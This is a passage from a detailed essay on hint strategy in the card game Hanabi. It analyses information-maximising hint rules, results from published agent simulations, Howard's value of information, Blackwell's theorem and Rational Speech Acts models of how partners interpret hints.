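One reason the rule comes so late in the list is that the hints above it lead more directly to a useful move. A hint about a playable card can produce a point on the partner's next turn, and a hint about a useless card can produce a safe discard, which regains the token. Such hints are not always very informative. In the example above, if no stack has been started, Ben's red 1 is playable, and he already knows that it is red. "1" is the only hint that would identify the card, but of the seven possible hints, it eliminates the fewest candidates.

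The information rule also comes after the other hint rules because it would otherwise stop them from ever being used. The agent can hint about a playable card only when a partner holds one, so that rule often fails and the agent tries the next. But some hint always touches the most cards, so the information rule can fire whenever a hint token remains, and the agent then never reaches the rules below it.

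### Tests of the hint rules

Van den Bergh compared four ways of choosing a hint in three-player self-play, dealing 10,000 decks and playing each ten times. The agents took hints literally. The table gives average scores for agents that discard the card most likely to be useless, first when they play a card only if they are certain it is playable, and then when they need to be only 60% sure.

| Hint rule | Plays only if certain | Plays at 60% |
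|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.77 | 7.39 |
| Most cards touched | 12.66 | 14.37 |
| Playable card, otherwise most cards touched | 12.85 | 15.41 |
| Playable card, then useless card, otherwise most cards touched | 10.78 | 12.71 |

Choosing the hint that touches the most cards scored roughly twice as high as hinting at random. This was the best result in this early literature for anything like an information rule, although the random baseline may have been very weak. The later paper's rules allow hints that touch no cards, so if the random agent chose freely among all ten colours and ranks, about a third of its hints to a fresh five-card hand would have touched nothing.

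Putting playable cards first added about a point for players who would play a card at 60% certainty, but only 0.2 points for players who insisted on full certainty. This is probably because a single hint about a playable card often leaves some doubt, so a cautious partner waits for a second hint while a bolder one plays at once.

Adding hints about useless cards lowered the score by 2.1 points for the cautious players and 2.7 for the bolder ones. The thesis doesn't explain why, but these hints may use more tokens than they recover. The agents discard early only if they are certain that a card is useless, and certainty can take two hints, while the discard regains only one token. The agent also passes up a hint that would have touched more cards.

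This makes the 2017 version puzzling, because it includes the rule that did so badly in the thesis, yet it averaged 16.95 with three players, against 15.4 for the original. Goodman later used the rebuilt rules and measured 17.7 with three players but only 13.8 with two. Walton-Rivers and colleagues note the improvement without finding its cause. They also write that a genetic algorithm produced the original rules, whereas the thesis describes choosing settings by hand based on earlier results. The two versions are best treated as different agents.

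Van den Bergh also tested whether players should sometimes discard when a hint is available. Choosing at random to discard lowered the average score. The best agent averaged 15.4 when it always gave a hint if it could, but 11.8 when it discarded instead on half of those occasions. The average for the agent that only maximised touched cards fell from 14.4 to 10.5. An agent that recognised when a discard was the better move might have done well, but this experiment did not include one.

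### Where evolution placed the rule

A person chose the order of the rules in all these lists. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, used a genetic algorithm to choose the order. They started with 200 random orderings of about 50 rules, tested each by playing games, and bred new orderings from the better ones for 500 generations. In some runs the agents played with copies of themselves, and in others with a fixed set of seven rule-based partners, including one that moved at random. The only version of TellMostInformation in the pool of rules was the one that counts total information.

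The paper prints one complete rule list, the best for mixed partners using the existing rules. The list does not include TellMostInformation, and its first hint rule is to tell a partner about a playable card. Its last three rules are, in order, to discard the oldest card, hint about a dispensable card, and hint at random. Discarding is illegal only when the team has all eight hint tokens, so the agent uses the last two rules only then. Van den Bergh's agent instead uses every token on hints before it discards a card it is unsure about.

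The evolved agent scored 11.45 with the seven partners, slightly above the 11.28 that Canaan and colleagues measured for the best hand-written agent. So an agent could do at least as well with those partners without an information rule. But the printed list is weak evidence against the rule. Any rule placed after "hint at random" never fires, because the agent always has a legal move by that point in the list, and selection favors placing such a rule higher only if doing so immediately improves the score.

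The researchers then added rules for clearer hints. One, TellUnambiguous, looks for a hint that touches many playable cards or few unplayable ones. In these later runs, some version of it was the first hint rule in 19 of the 30 best lists evolved for self-play, but in only 7 of the 30 best evolved for mixed partners. With mixed partners, a common choice was to complete the information about a partly known playable card. The best combined agents averaged 19.32 in self-play and 11.65 with mixed partners. Canaan and colleagues do not claim statistical rigour for their rule counts, but the hint rules they single out as successful all depend on which cards are playable, and none simply maximises information.

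### The 2017 test with mixed partners

Walton-Rivers and colleagues had already tested the hand-written agents with unfamiliar partners. They put one copy of each agent into a team whose other members all followed the same strategy, one of seven. They used 200 random seeds, four team sizes and two repeats, which gives $200\times4\times7\times2=11{,}200$ games per agent.

Besides Outer and the van den Bergh agent, the test included two agents created for the study, IGGI and Piers, neither of which has a rule for choosing the most informative hint. IGGI plays a card only when certain it is playable and hints only about playable cards. Otherwise it discards a card it knows is useless or, if it knows of none, its oldest card. Piers is similar but takes some risks, and it also hints about dispensable cards when tokens run low.

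| Agent | All games | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.18 | 11.91 | 11.67 | 10.89 | 10.26 |
| IGGI | 10.96 | 11.76 | 11.29 | 10.71 | 10.09 |
| Van den Bergh | 10.88 | 10.55 | 11.76 | 10.91 | 10.29 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 10.55 | 10.64 | 9.99 | 9.62 |
| Random | 4.59 | 1.68 | 4.30 | 5.83 | 6.53 |

The overall scores are low partly because the seven partner strategies included random play and a deliberately flawed agent. The seven also included Piers, IGGI, Outer and the van den Bergh agent, so each of these four played a seventh of its games with copies of itself.

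The gap in average score between IGGI and the van den Bergh agent is too small to mean much. Each average has a standard error of 0.06, and when Canaan and colleagues repeated the test, the van den Bergh agent came out slightly ahead, at 11.02 against 10.98. With two players, though, the van den Bergh agent trailed IGGI by 1.2 points, while it did at least as well in every larger team. Nobody has shown whether its hints caused the two-player deficit.

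The agents' value as partners follows a similar pattern. In *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, the winning agent for mixed partners averaged 17.5 with the van den Bergh agent, 17.2 with IGGI and 18.1 with Piers, but only 13.1 with Internal, which forgets what it has told others.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the information rule. The van den Bergh agent also differs from IGGI in how much risk it takes, its hints about useless cards and its choice of discards. Isolating the effect would require changing only the information rule, for instance by replacing it with a random hint or a discard. Van den Bergh's comparison of hints that touch the most cards with random hints comes closest, but there the rule chose every hint, and the partners were copies of the same agent, which took hints literally.

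These agents are now mainly of historical interest. By the time of Goodman's report, Foerster and colleagues' learning agent had scored 23.9 in two-player self-play, about ten points more than the rebuilt van den Bergh agent.

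## Why can the most informative hint be a poor move?

A player can learn a lot from a hint without learning what to do. Suppose Ann and Ben are starting a two-player game, and Ben holds the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5 and blue 1, in that order. All the stacks are empty and Ann has given no hints. To keep the numbers simple, we ignore the cards Ben can see in Ann's hand, so each of his cards could be any of the 50. The hand is adapted from an example by Eger and colleagues, in which a player has four red cards, none of them playable.

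Ann can choose from seven hints. "Red" touches four cards, and the others touch one each. The probability that "red" would touch exactly the first four cards is

$$\frac{10\times9\times8\times7\times40}{50\times49\times48\times47\times46}=0.00079,$$

which is a surprisal of 10.30 bits.

| Hint | Surprisal (bits) | Chance that a touched card is playable | Chance that an untouched card is playable |
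|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 10.30 | 30% | 30% |
| "5" | 3.83 | 0% | 33% |
| "1" | 3.75 | 100% | 0% |
| "Blue" | 3.54 | 30% | 30% |
| "2", "3" or "4" | 3.54 | 0% | 37.5% |

"Red" has by far the highest surprisal. It also touches the most cards and eliminates the most candidates, 85 of 125 compared with 40 for any other hint. But it gives Ben no better idea of what to play, whereas after "1" he knows that his fifth card is a 1 and can play it for a guaranteed point, since every stack is empty.

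Before any stacks are started, a card is playable only if it is a 1, whatever its colour. Fifteen of the 50 cards in the deck are 1s, and so are three of the ten red cards. Learning that a card is red therefore leaves its chance of being playable at 3 in 10, so it gives zero bits of information about playability.

Across the whole hand, "red" does give Ben a little information about playability. It raises the chance that at least one of the first four cards is playable from 77% to 83%, because four cards drawn from just the ten red ones are more likely to include a playable 1. But Ben cannot tell which card it would be. Measured by the divergence of his new beliefs from his old ones, 0.05 of the 10.30 bits from "red" are about which cards are playable. All 3.75 bits from "1" are about playability, because the 1s are exactly the playable cards.

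Ann can also give "red" later. If no cards move between the hints, the two supply 14.62 bits together in either order: 10.30 for "red" and then 4.32 for "1", or 3.75 for "1" and then 10.87 for "red". An agent that chooses greedily by surprisal gives "red" first and "1" second, so it finds a good pair of hints but makes Ben wait an extra round to play the blue 1. If Ben plays that card before Ann hints "red", he will also learn something from the hint about the card he draws to replace it.

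### What a hint is worth

Shannon's measure of information excludes consequences by design. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, objected to using it for decisions in a 1966 article, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). In his example, if losing all your money on the stock market is exactly as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure.

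Howard's alternative was to measure information by how much it improves a decision. Let $u(d,x)$ be the payoff from decision $d$ when the truth is $x$. The value of learning $y$ is the expected payoff of somebody who decides after learning it, minus the expected payoff of somebody who decides without it:

$$V=\sum_y P(y)\max_d E[u(d,X)\mid y]-\max_d E[u(d,X)].$$

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. All values in each range are equally likely. With no further information, the company's best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own costs would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96.

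The rival bid is twice as uncertain as the costs, so learning it to the same precision provides only one more bit. Knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can act on it more effectively, by bidding slightly less than the rival whenever the contract is worth having.

Ann can apply the same idea to hints. Let $J(b)$ be the expected final score when Ben's beliefs are $b$, and let $b_a$ be his beliefs after hint $a$. The net worth of the hint is

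$$G(a)=J(b_a)-J(b)-c,$$

where $c$ is the number of points the team can expect to lose by spending a token and Ann's turn. All hints cost a token and a turn, so $c$ cancels when Ann compares one hint with another. It matters when she compares a hint with a play or a discard, and because $G$ is in points, she can make that comparison directly.

The hint "1" is probably worth less than a full point, even though it guarantees a point on Ben's next turn, because the team might well have played a blue 1 later anyway. The hint saves time and gives Ben a useful move now.

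Howard's $V$ is an average over what one might learn, and it is never negative for somebody who decides optimally. Ann can see Ben's hand, so she needs the hint's value for that particular hand, which can be negative even if Ben takes the hint literally. Suppose later in the game every stack except red stands at 1, and Ben still holds his four red cards without knowing their colour. If Ann hints 2, she touches only the red 2. As far as Ben knows, eight of the ten 2s in the deck would be playable. If he plays any card that is at least 60% likely to be playable, as van den Bergh's agent does, he plays the red 2 and loses a life. The hint was true and gave him a lot of information about playability, but it made his next move worse.

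Calculating $G$ requires predicting what Ben will do, and a search program can play badly when its predictions are poor. Van den Bergh and colleagues tried a program that simulated the next few turns after each possible move, adding a point for each card played and subtracting increasing penalties for errors. Its simulated partners moved mostly at random, so they made little use of hints. Goodman reports that the program averaged 14.5 points, against 15.4 for the best list of simple rules.

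Another common kind of search fails for a different reason, which is that it fills in the unseen cards at random at the start of each simulation and then lets every simulated player act on them, even the cards in their own hand. As Goodman explains, if Ben holds a playable red 2, the search assumes he will play it whatever Ann does, so hints look worthless. In the tests with mixed partners by Walton-Rivers and colleagues, a search of this kind averaged 5.9 points. A version that predicted its partners' moves using copies of their actual strategies averaged 10.74 and was the best agent tested in games of three, four and five players. An agent rarely has copies of its partners' strategies, and one attraction of an information rule is that it doesn't need to predict their moves.

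### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem gives the conditions under which one source of information is better than another for every purpose. Having the most bits isn't enough for a hint to meet those conditions, so Ann still needs to work out what Ben will do in response.

The theorem compares signals. A signal gives one of several readings, with probabilities that depend on the true state of the world. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls signal $A$ more informative than signal $B$ if a decision-maker can do at least as well with $A$ in every decision problem. The theorem is that this holds exactly when $B$ is a garbled version of $A$, meaning that somebody who saw only $A$'s reading could reproduce $B$ by adding random noise. In symbols, there must be probabilities $\lambda(z\mid y)$ that do not depend on the state $x$, such that

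$$P_B(z\mid x)=\sum_y\lambda(z\mid y)\,P_A(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every state }x.$$

One direction is easy to prove. If $B$ is a garbled version of $A$, a person with $A$ can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with $B$. The other direction is harder, and Blackwell (1951) proved it only for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with a proof for signals with finitely many readings and extends the result to all signals.

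Because hints have exact answers, "red" is more informative than "1" in Blackwell's sense only if knowing which cards are red always settles which cards are 1s. It doesn't, and knowing which cards are 1s doesn't always settle which are red. The same is true of any two different hints to a hand that has received none. Under Blackwell's order, a new hint is at least as good as a repeated one, and two free hints are at least as good as either alone, but the order doesn't rank the hints that Ann has to choose between.

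Counting bits ranks any two hints, but it is a much weaker test than Blackwell's. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, explains that a more informative signal must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much as the other by every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy, which is measured in bits, is only one of these measures. A signal can therefore provide more bits than another but reduce uncertainty less by a measure that matters more for the decision.

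Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example with three states and two signals, each of which reads 0 or 1:

| State | Probability | Signal A reads 1 | Signal B reads 1 | What pays 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/3 of the time | Never | Nothing |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time | The first action |
| 2 | 1/4 | Always | Always | The second action |

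Signal B supplies 0.66 bits on average and signal A only 0.31, but the decision-maker can earn at most 1/2 a point on average with A and 3/8 with B. B is good at detecting state 0, where no action earns a point, but it is worse than A at separating the two states in which the choice of action matters. "Red" has the same fault in Ben's hand, since most of its bits separate hands that call for the same move.

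Rauh and colleagues prove that B supplies at least as many bits as A whatever the probabilities of the states. Information theorists call B "more capable" than A. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) notes that being more capable doesn't guarantee better decisions, whereas being higher in Blackwell's order does.

Even if one hint were higher in Blackwell's order, the theorem might not apply to Ann and Ben. It assumes a single decision-maker who uses the signal optimally. Ben may follow a fixed rule, such as playing a card once he is 60% certain of it, or he may read a meaning into the hint that Ann did not intend. In a larger team, several players also hear the same hint and then act in turn. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) extends the theorem to information spread among several players, but needs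 a different notion of garbling. The theorem also compares signals before anyone knows their outcomes, whereas Ann already knows which of Ben's cards each hint would match when she chooses one.

### What greedy choice guarantees

So far the case against the rule rests on a single hint, but Ann will give many during a game. A defender could argue that choosing the most informative one each time should tell Ben what he holds efficiently. A theorem supports this argument, though it guarantees less than it seems to.

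Suppose that Ben's hand stays fixed and that he takes hints literally. Each hint $a$ then rules out a set $E_a$ of false hands, namely those that would have matched the hint differently. A set $A$ of hints rules out every hand that at least one of them rules out. If $w$ is the total probability that Ben originally gave to a set of hands, the amount eliminated is

$$f(A)=w\Big(\bigcup_{a\in A}E_a\Big).$$

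Choosing $k$ hints to make this as large as possible is a maximum coverage problem. The greedy method is to choose, at each step, the hint that eliminates the most remaining probability. This is the same as choosing the hint with the highest surprisal, because that hint leaves the least probability.

Greedy choice always eliminates at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best set of $k$ hints would. To see why, let $M$ be the amount that the best set eliminates and $f_i$ the amount that greedy choice has eliminated after $i$ hints. The best set must cover at least $M-f_i$ that greedy choice has not yet covered. Since it contains only $k$ hints, at least one of them covers $(M-f_i)/k$ or more of this remainder. The next greedy hint does at least as well, so

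$$M-f_{i+1}\le\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)(M-f_i).$$

Each step therefore shrinks the shortfall by a factor of at least $1-1/k$. After $k$ steps,

$$M-f_k\le\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^kM\le\frac{M}{e}.$$

The same proof works if Ann counts eliminated candidates for each card instead of eliminated hands.

The guarantee is almost useless for Ben's hand, because any first hint beats the 63% bound. Even "Blue", which is among the least informative hints Ann could give, eliminates 91.4% of the probability. "Red" eliminates 99.92%. These percentages are close, but they correspond to 3.54 and 10.30 bits, so a bound on the share of probability eliminated is a poor guide to the number of bits.

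The proof would not work for bits directly because it relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a hint can never eliminate more after other hints than it would have on its own. Surprisal lacks this property, since "Red" supplies 10.30 bits as a first hint but 10.87 after "1".

The bound also doesn't carry over to the score. After "red", only 0.08% of the original probability remains, but hands with an unplayable first card make up 70% of that remainder. Ruling out nearly all the probability doesn't help Ben if his best move still depends on which of the remaining hands he holds.

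Hints can also be worth more together than separately. In Howard's example, learning both the costs and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. The effect can be much stronger in Hanabi. Suppose the red and blue stacks stand at 1, the others are empty, and Ben knows nothing about his red 2. "Red" would make it 22% likely to be playable and "2" would make it 40% likely, so a careful player would not play it after either hint alone. After both, he would know it is playable. An agent that chose each hint by its immediate effect on Ben's next move would assign no value to either hint alone.

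### How many hints there are to spend

The ceiling of 29 hints in a two-player game, which Bard and colleagues calculated, is one case of a general formula. With $p$ players holding $h$ cards each, the most hints a team can give on the way to a perfect score is

$$8+4+\big(50-25-p(h-1)\big).$$

The 8 is the number of starting tokens, and the 4 is the number earned from completed stacks. The bracketed term is the number of possible discards, since each player holds at least $h-1$ cards at the end.

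| Players | Possible discards | Most hints | Hints per card played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 29 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 13 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 22 | 0.88 |

Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, a strategy guide on a website for playing board games, gives the same totals. These are upper limits. A failed play uses up a surplus card without regaining a token, so the team loses a hint as well as a life.

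With two players, each hint has to lead to 0.86 plays on average. If players needed to know both the colour and the rank of every card they play, they would have to learn 50 facts, or 1.7 per hint. "Red" is well above that average because it gives Ben four of these facts, one about each of four cards that the team wants to play. "1" gives him only one, but it is enough for him to play the blue 1.

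However, much of what a hint reveals never gets used. Even in a perfect game, half of the deck ends up in the discard pile or in somebody's hand. What a player knew about a discarded card was useful only if it helped them choose what to discard.

Board Game Arena advises players never to hint at useless cards. The hint uses a token and the discard regains it, so the team gains nothing. Without the hint, the player would probably have discarded the card eventually, for a net gain of one token. The advice is consistent with the results of van den Bergh's agents, which scored lower when they had a rule for such hints.

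The guide's opening example shows how a hint that touches many cards can waste information. Alice is about to give the first hint in a three-player game. Barry holds two green 1s, a blue 1, a white 3 and a yellow 2, and Carla's only low card is another blue 1. Hinting 1 to Barry would touch three cards, more than any other hint. But once he plays one green 1, the other is useless, and the team can play only one of the two blue 1s. The guide recommends a hint that touches only Carla's blue 1.

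How much a team gives up by spending a turn on a hint also varies. Near the end of the game, using up a turn can help the team, so a hint with no information can be the best move. The guide describes a three-player game with one card left in the deck and the green stack at 3. The player who moves third holds the green 4 and green 5. If either of the others draws the last card, the third player gets only one more turn and can play only the 4. If both give a hint instead, the third player can play the 4, draw the last card and then play the 5 in the final round. Any legal hint will do, even one that repeats what everybody knows.

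### Cards that the team cannot afford to lose

Some hints are valuable because they stop a player from doing something. The deck has only one red 5, so if Ben discards his, the team can score at most 24. Suppose it is his oldest card, and that when he has nothing better to do, he discards his oldest card unless he knows the team needs it.

If two tokens are left, Ann can hint 1 now and 5 on her next turn, because Ben will play the blue 1 in between. If only one token is left, hinting 1 protects the red 5 for just one turn. After Ben plays the blue 1, Ann has no token left to warn him about the 5. She can discard to regain one, but Ben moves next and may discard the 5. With one token, she should probably hint 5 and leave the blue 1 for later, especially as the deck has two more copies of the blue 1.

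These two hints have surprisals of 3.83 and 3.75 bits, regardless of how many tokens remain. "Red" would not work as a warning, because one card in ten is a 5 both in the whole deck and among the red cards. Ben would learn nothing about whether his oldest card was irreplaceable.

Low cards can be even more urgent. If the other red 2 is already in the discard pile, losing Ben's copy would lower the team's maximum score by four points. The hint "2" would supply about as many bits as before, but it would now protect most of Ben's hand.

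Agents can look for such dangers directly. Chirra and colleagues describe a Hanabi-playing program, written by the language model Claude Fable 5.1, that predicts which card its partner would discard before and after each possible hint. It can then choose a hint that prevents a harmful discard, if the partner behaves roughly as predicted.

Despite the usual advice against pointing out useless cards, a hint about them can sometimes serve as a warning. In another example from Board Game Arena, all the 1s have been played, and a player holds two 1s along with a yellow 3 and a green 4 that the team must keep. The 3 and 4 are the player's oldest cards, so they will be discarded next. Hinting 4 would protect only the green 4. Hinting 1 identifies two safe discards, which protects both the 3 and the 4 for at least two discards.

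Warnings also have limits, because a protected card takes up space in a player's hand until the team can play it. Van den Bergh gives an extreme case in which one player is dealt all five 5s and the other only 4s. Neither can play anything, and once they run out of hints and spare 4s, they have to discard a card they need. Ben has a mild version of this problem, since he can't usefully play or discard any of his red cards until somebody finds a red 1.

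### When choosing by information makes sense

"Red" is a poor first hint for Ben, but a good one to give him later. Ignoring the cards Ben draws along the way, suppose Ann hints "1", then "red", "2", "3" and "4". Ben plays the blue 1 after the first hint. The next three hints identify the red 2 and the red 3. The last identifies the red 4 and also the red 5, since the only other card left is red and is not a 1, 2, 3 or 4. Ann has used five hints for five plays, which is within the two-player budget of 1.16 hints per play, because the single hint "red" told Ben the colour of four cards.

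Knowing the colour can also prevent mistakes. In the earlier example where every stack except red stood at 1, the hint "2" led Ben to play his red 2 too soon. He would have kept the card if he had already known it was red. Eger and colleagues accept that, for agents that take hints literally, a hint that rules out many possibilities at once reduces the number of hints needed later. They object to using such hints with human partners, who tend to assume that a hint calls for immediate action.

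The long-term benefits are hard to calculate because they depend on future draws and on what the other players do. An information score is easier to calculate and can be used instead. It is likely to be a reasonable substitute when nobody has an unhinted playable card, no irreplaceable card is in danger, and the touched cards are likely to be played eventually. Following the score also loses little when the team has all eight tokens, because a player with no safe play must give a hint anyway.

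The simulations by van den Bergh and colleagues are good evidence that literal players, at least, should hint about playable cards before falling back on the most informative hint. Under all twelve combinations of four discard rules and three thresholds for playing a card, hinting about the most cards beat hinting at random, and putting playable cards first added another 0.7 to 1.4 points.

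## What does a partner infer from the choice of hint?

When Ann hints red, Ben learns which of his cards are red. He also learns that Ann chose "red" over the other hints she could have given. If he knows something about how she chooses, he can infer more about his hand than the hint literally tells him.

Let $\pi(a\mid x)$ be the probability that Ann gives hint $a$ when Ben's hand is $x$. By Bayes' rule, Ben's belief in a hand should be proportional to the probability he gave it before the hint, times the probability that Ann would give this hint if he held it:

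$$P'(x)=\frac{P(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,\pi(a\mid x')}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ range over the hands that fit the hint's literal content.

A literal receiver rules out the hands that don't fit the hint and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. This is correct only if Ann was equally likely to give the hint for every hand that fits. Fukushima and colleagues describe a giver who meets this condition by picking one of Ben's cards at random and naming its colour or rank. If the giver tosses a coin between colour and rank, and $k$ of Ben's five cards are red, the chance of "red" is $k/10$. Ben can see $k$ from the hint, so he learns nothing more from the giver's choice.

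Most sensible givers don't meet the condition. Fukushima and colleagues ran 2.06 million simulated plays with givers who did meet it, and the failure rate was within 0.01 percentage points of the literal prediction. When the givers hinted at playable cards instead, the failure rate was 1.15 to 15.5 percentage points lower than the literal prediction.

### How much the choice adds

Suppose no stack has been started, and Ann says "green", which touches only Ben's newest card. As before, we ignore the cards Ben can see in Ann's hand. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so a literal receiver gives the card a 30% chance of being playable. But suppose Ben thinks Ann is five times as likely to say "green" when the card is a green 1 as when it is any other green card. The odds that it is playable are then $3\times5$ to 7, or 68%. A player who acts at 60% certainty would play it, and would do so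 whenever the likelihood ratio was at least 3.5.

The information in the hint now has two parts. Write $L(x)=P(x)/P(y)$ for the literal receiver's belief after the response $y$. Since $P'/P$ is $P'/L$ times $L/P$, and $L/P$ is $1/P(y)$ for every surviving hand,

$$D(P'\,\|\,P)=S(y)+D(P'\,\|\,L).$$

The first term is the surprisal of the literal content. The second is the information Ben infers from Ann's choice, and it is never negative. In this example, the literal content supplies 3.54 bits, but none of them are about whether the green card is playable. Ann's choice supplies only 0.45 bits, all about whether that card is playable.

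If Ann chose "green" for a reason unrelated to whether the card is playable, its chance of being playable is still 30%, and Ben is about to take a much bigger risk than he thinks. The divergence is still 0.45 bits, because it measures how far his beliefs moved, not whether they moved in the right direction. An agent that scores hints by literal content leaves out this second term, even though the inference it measures may determine what the partner does next.

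### What a most-information rule gives away

When a giver follows an information rule, her partner can also learn from which hint she chooses. Suppose Ann always touches as many cards as she can and breaks ties in favour of red, and Ben knows this. She says "red", touching his first two cards. Ben can infer that no colour or rank appears more than twice in his hand, because Ann would have named it instead.

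With a fresh deck, a literal receiver would still give a 34% chance to hands with three or more cards of one colour or rank. Ruling out these hands adds 0.60 bits to the 5.57 bits of literal content. It also makes each of Ben's cards slightly less likely to be playable. The deck has more 1s than cards of any other rank, so many of the excluded hands contained three 1s, and the chance that each card is a 1 falls from 30% to 26%.

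Sometimes such an inference rules out a possible rank for a card. Suppose Ben knows that two of his older cards are 5s, and he has just drawn a new card. Ann says "green", which touches two cards. If the new card were a 5, the hint "5" would have touched three cards, so Ben concludes that the new card isn't a 5 and that he can discard it without losing one.

But Ben is assuming that Ann counts every card she touches. If she counts only new matches, "5" would score at most one, and "green" would score two if Ben knew neither card's colour. She would then say "green" even if the new card were a 5, and Ben might discard it. So he needs to know which version of the rule Ann uses.

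### Why a person might play one of four unplayable cards

People who play Hanabi together for the first time don't know each other's rules, but they can still draw on habits from ordinary conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. He grouped listeners' expectations into four categories. A speaker should give as much information as is required and no more (quantity), try to say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation), and, among other things, avoid obscurity and ambiguity (manner).

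Grice expected the same of people who work together without talking. If he is mixing the ingredients for a cake, he doesn't expect his helper to hand him an oven cloth, though he might want one later. The hint "red" was also premature when Ben held the red 2 to red 5 and the blue 1, because no stack had been started and he could play only the blue 1.

Ben may assume that Ann meant the hint to help him at once. Grice was unsure whether giving too much information breaks a rule or merely wastes time, but noted that it can mislead hearers who think the extra information must have a point. If Ben is certain that Ann would not say "red" unless he had a playable red card, he can rule out every hand without one. That alone raises each red card's chance of being playable only from 30% to 36%, so he still has to guess which one she meant. This example is based on one by Eger and colleagues, who suggest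 that a person would also consider the order in which the cards were drawn. Ben might settle on the newest red card and play it. The team would then lose a life, and if the card was the red 5, the team would also lose the only copy of that card.

Ben's reasoning would have worked with many partners. In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) describe a player who is told "your leftmost card is a two" when the 1s of some colours are on the table. They write that most players would assume the card is playable, although the hint leaves out its colour. This saves the team a second hint, but the giver has to predict correctly how the partner will read the first. Canaan and colleagues warn that such conventions can easily backfire when players don't share them.

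### The Rational Speech Acts model

Linguists and cognitive scientists have a mathematical version of Grice's idea, called Rational Speech Acts. In the basic form that Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe, it has three layers. A literal listener rules out the states of the world in which an utterance would be false. A speaker chooses utterances by their effect on this listener. A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. If $s$ is the true state and $u$ an utterance with cost $C(u)$, the speaker's probability of choosing $u$ is

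$$P_S(u\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_L(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big),$$

where $P_L$ is the literal listener's belief and $\alpha$ controls how strictly the speaker picks the best option.

In the standard example, a speaker has one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two objects, but a speaker who means the circle could say "circle", which fits only one. With $\alpha=1$ and equal costs, this speaker says "blue" a third of the time, while a speaker who means the blue square says it half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of $\tfrac12/(\tfrac12+\tfrac13)=0.6$.

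In Hanabi, the model's speaker is an information maximiser. If Ben's hand is $x$, a literal receiver's belief in it after a hint is $P(x)/P(y)$. Ann can't change $P(x)$, and every hint uses one token, so the speaker ranks hints by surprisal alone. With a large $\alpha$, the speaker always gives the hint with the highest surprisal. Even with $\alpha=1$, if Ben holds four red cards and a blue 1, the speaker would say "red" about 94% of the time and "1" about 1% of the time.

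So the basic model doesn't explain why Ben would play a red card. A listener who expected this kind of speaker would find nothing odd about the hint "red" and would have no reason to infer that a red card is playable. Scontras and colleagues show that, with a uniform prior, the speaker's formula splits into three factors, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. No factor corresponds to his maxim of relation. In Hanabi, legal hints are always true and each uses one hint token, so the model's speaker can choose between them only by quantity.

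*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) makes the same criticism, that a speaker who aims only at accurate beliefs has no notion of relevance. It proposes instead a speaker who maximises the expected payoff of the listener's response to the utterance. This is close to the net worth $G(a)$ that the previous section defined for hints. A listener who expects such a speaker does have a reason to treat "red" as advice about the next move.

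### Osawa's hand-inference agent

An early Hanabi agent built by Osawa infers its hand from what its partner did. It plays like Outer, which takes hints literally, but adds a step for when its partner has no playable card to hint about. The agent lists every hand it could be holding. For each one, it reconstructs the partner's view on the previous turn and works out what it would have done in the partner's place. If that differs from what the partner did, it rules out the hand. In terms of Bayes' rule, it treats $\pi(a\mid x)$ as either zero or one.

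For each of its cards, the agent then counts how often each identity occurs among the remaining hands. If the most common identity occurs more than 2.5 times as often as the next, the agent assumes the card has that identity. Osawa chose the threshold by trying different values in earlier simulations.

Osawa gives the example of a partner who says that the agent's rightmost card is green when no stack has been started. A partner who thinks like the agent is more likely to mention the card if it is playable, so the agent takes it to be the green 1 and plays it. Counting copies alone would not have been enough, because a fresh deck has three green 1s and two green 2s, which makes a 1 only 1.5 times as likely as a 2.

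With a partner of the same kind, the agent averaged 15.85 points, 1.3 more than Outer, a gap of about four standard errors. The agent looked back only one turn to limit computation.

The method can also draw on moves that aren't hints. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, a later study using a version of the agent, describes a case in which the green stack is at 1, the agent knows it holds a green card, and the partner discards. The partner would have given a hint to show that a green 2 was playable or that another green 1 was useless, so the card is probably a 3 or higher. The study notes that the 2015 experiments assumed both players used the same algorithm, which guarantees a good model of the partner. Eger's later agents, described in *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020), can also use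 the timing of a partner's moves as evidence.

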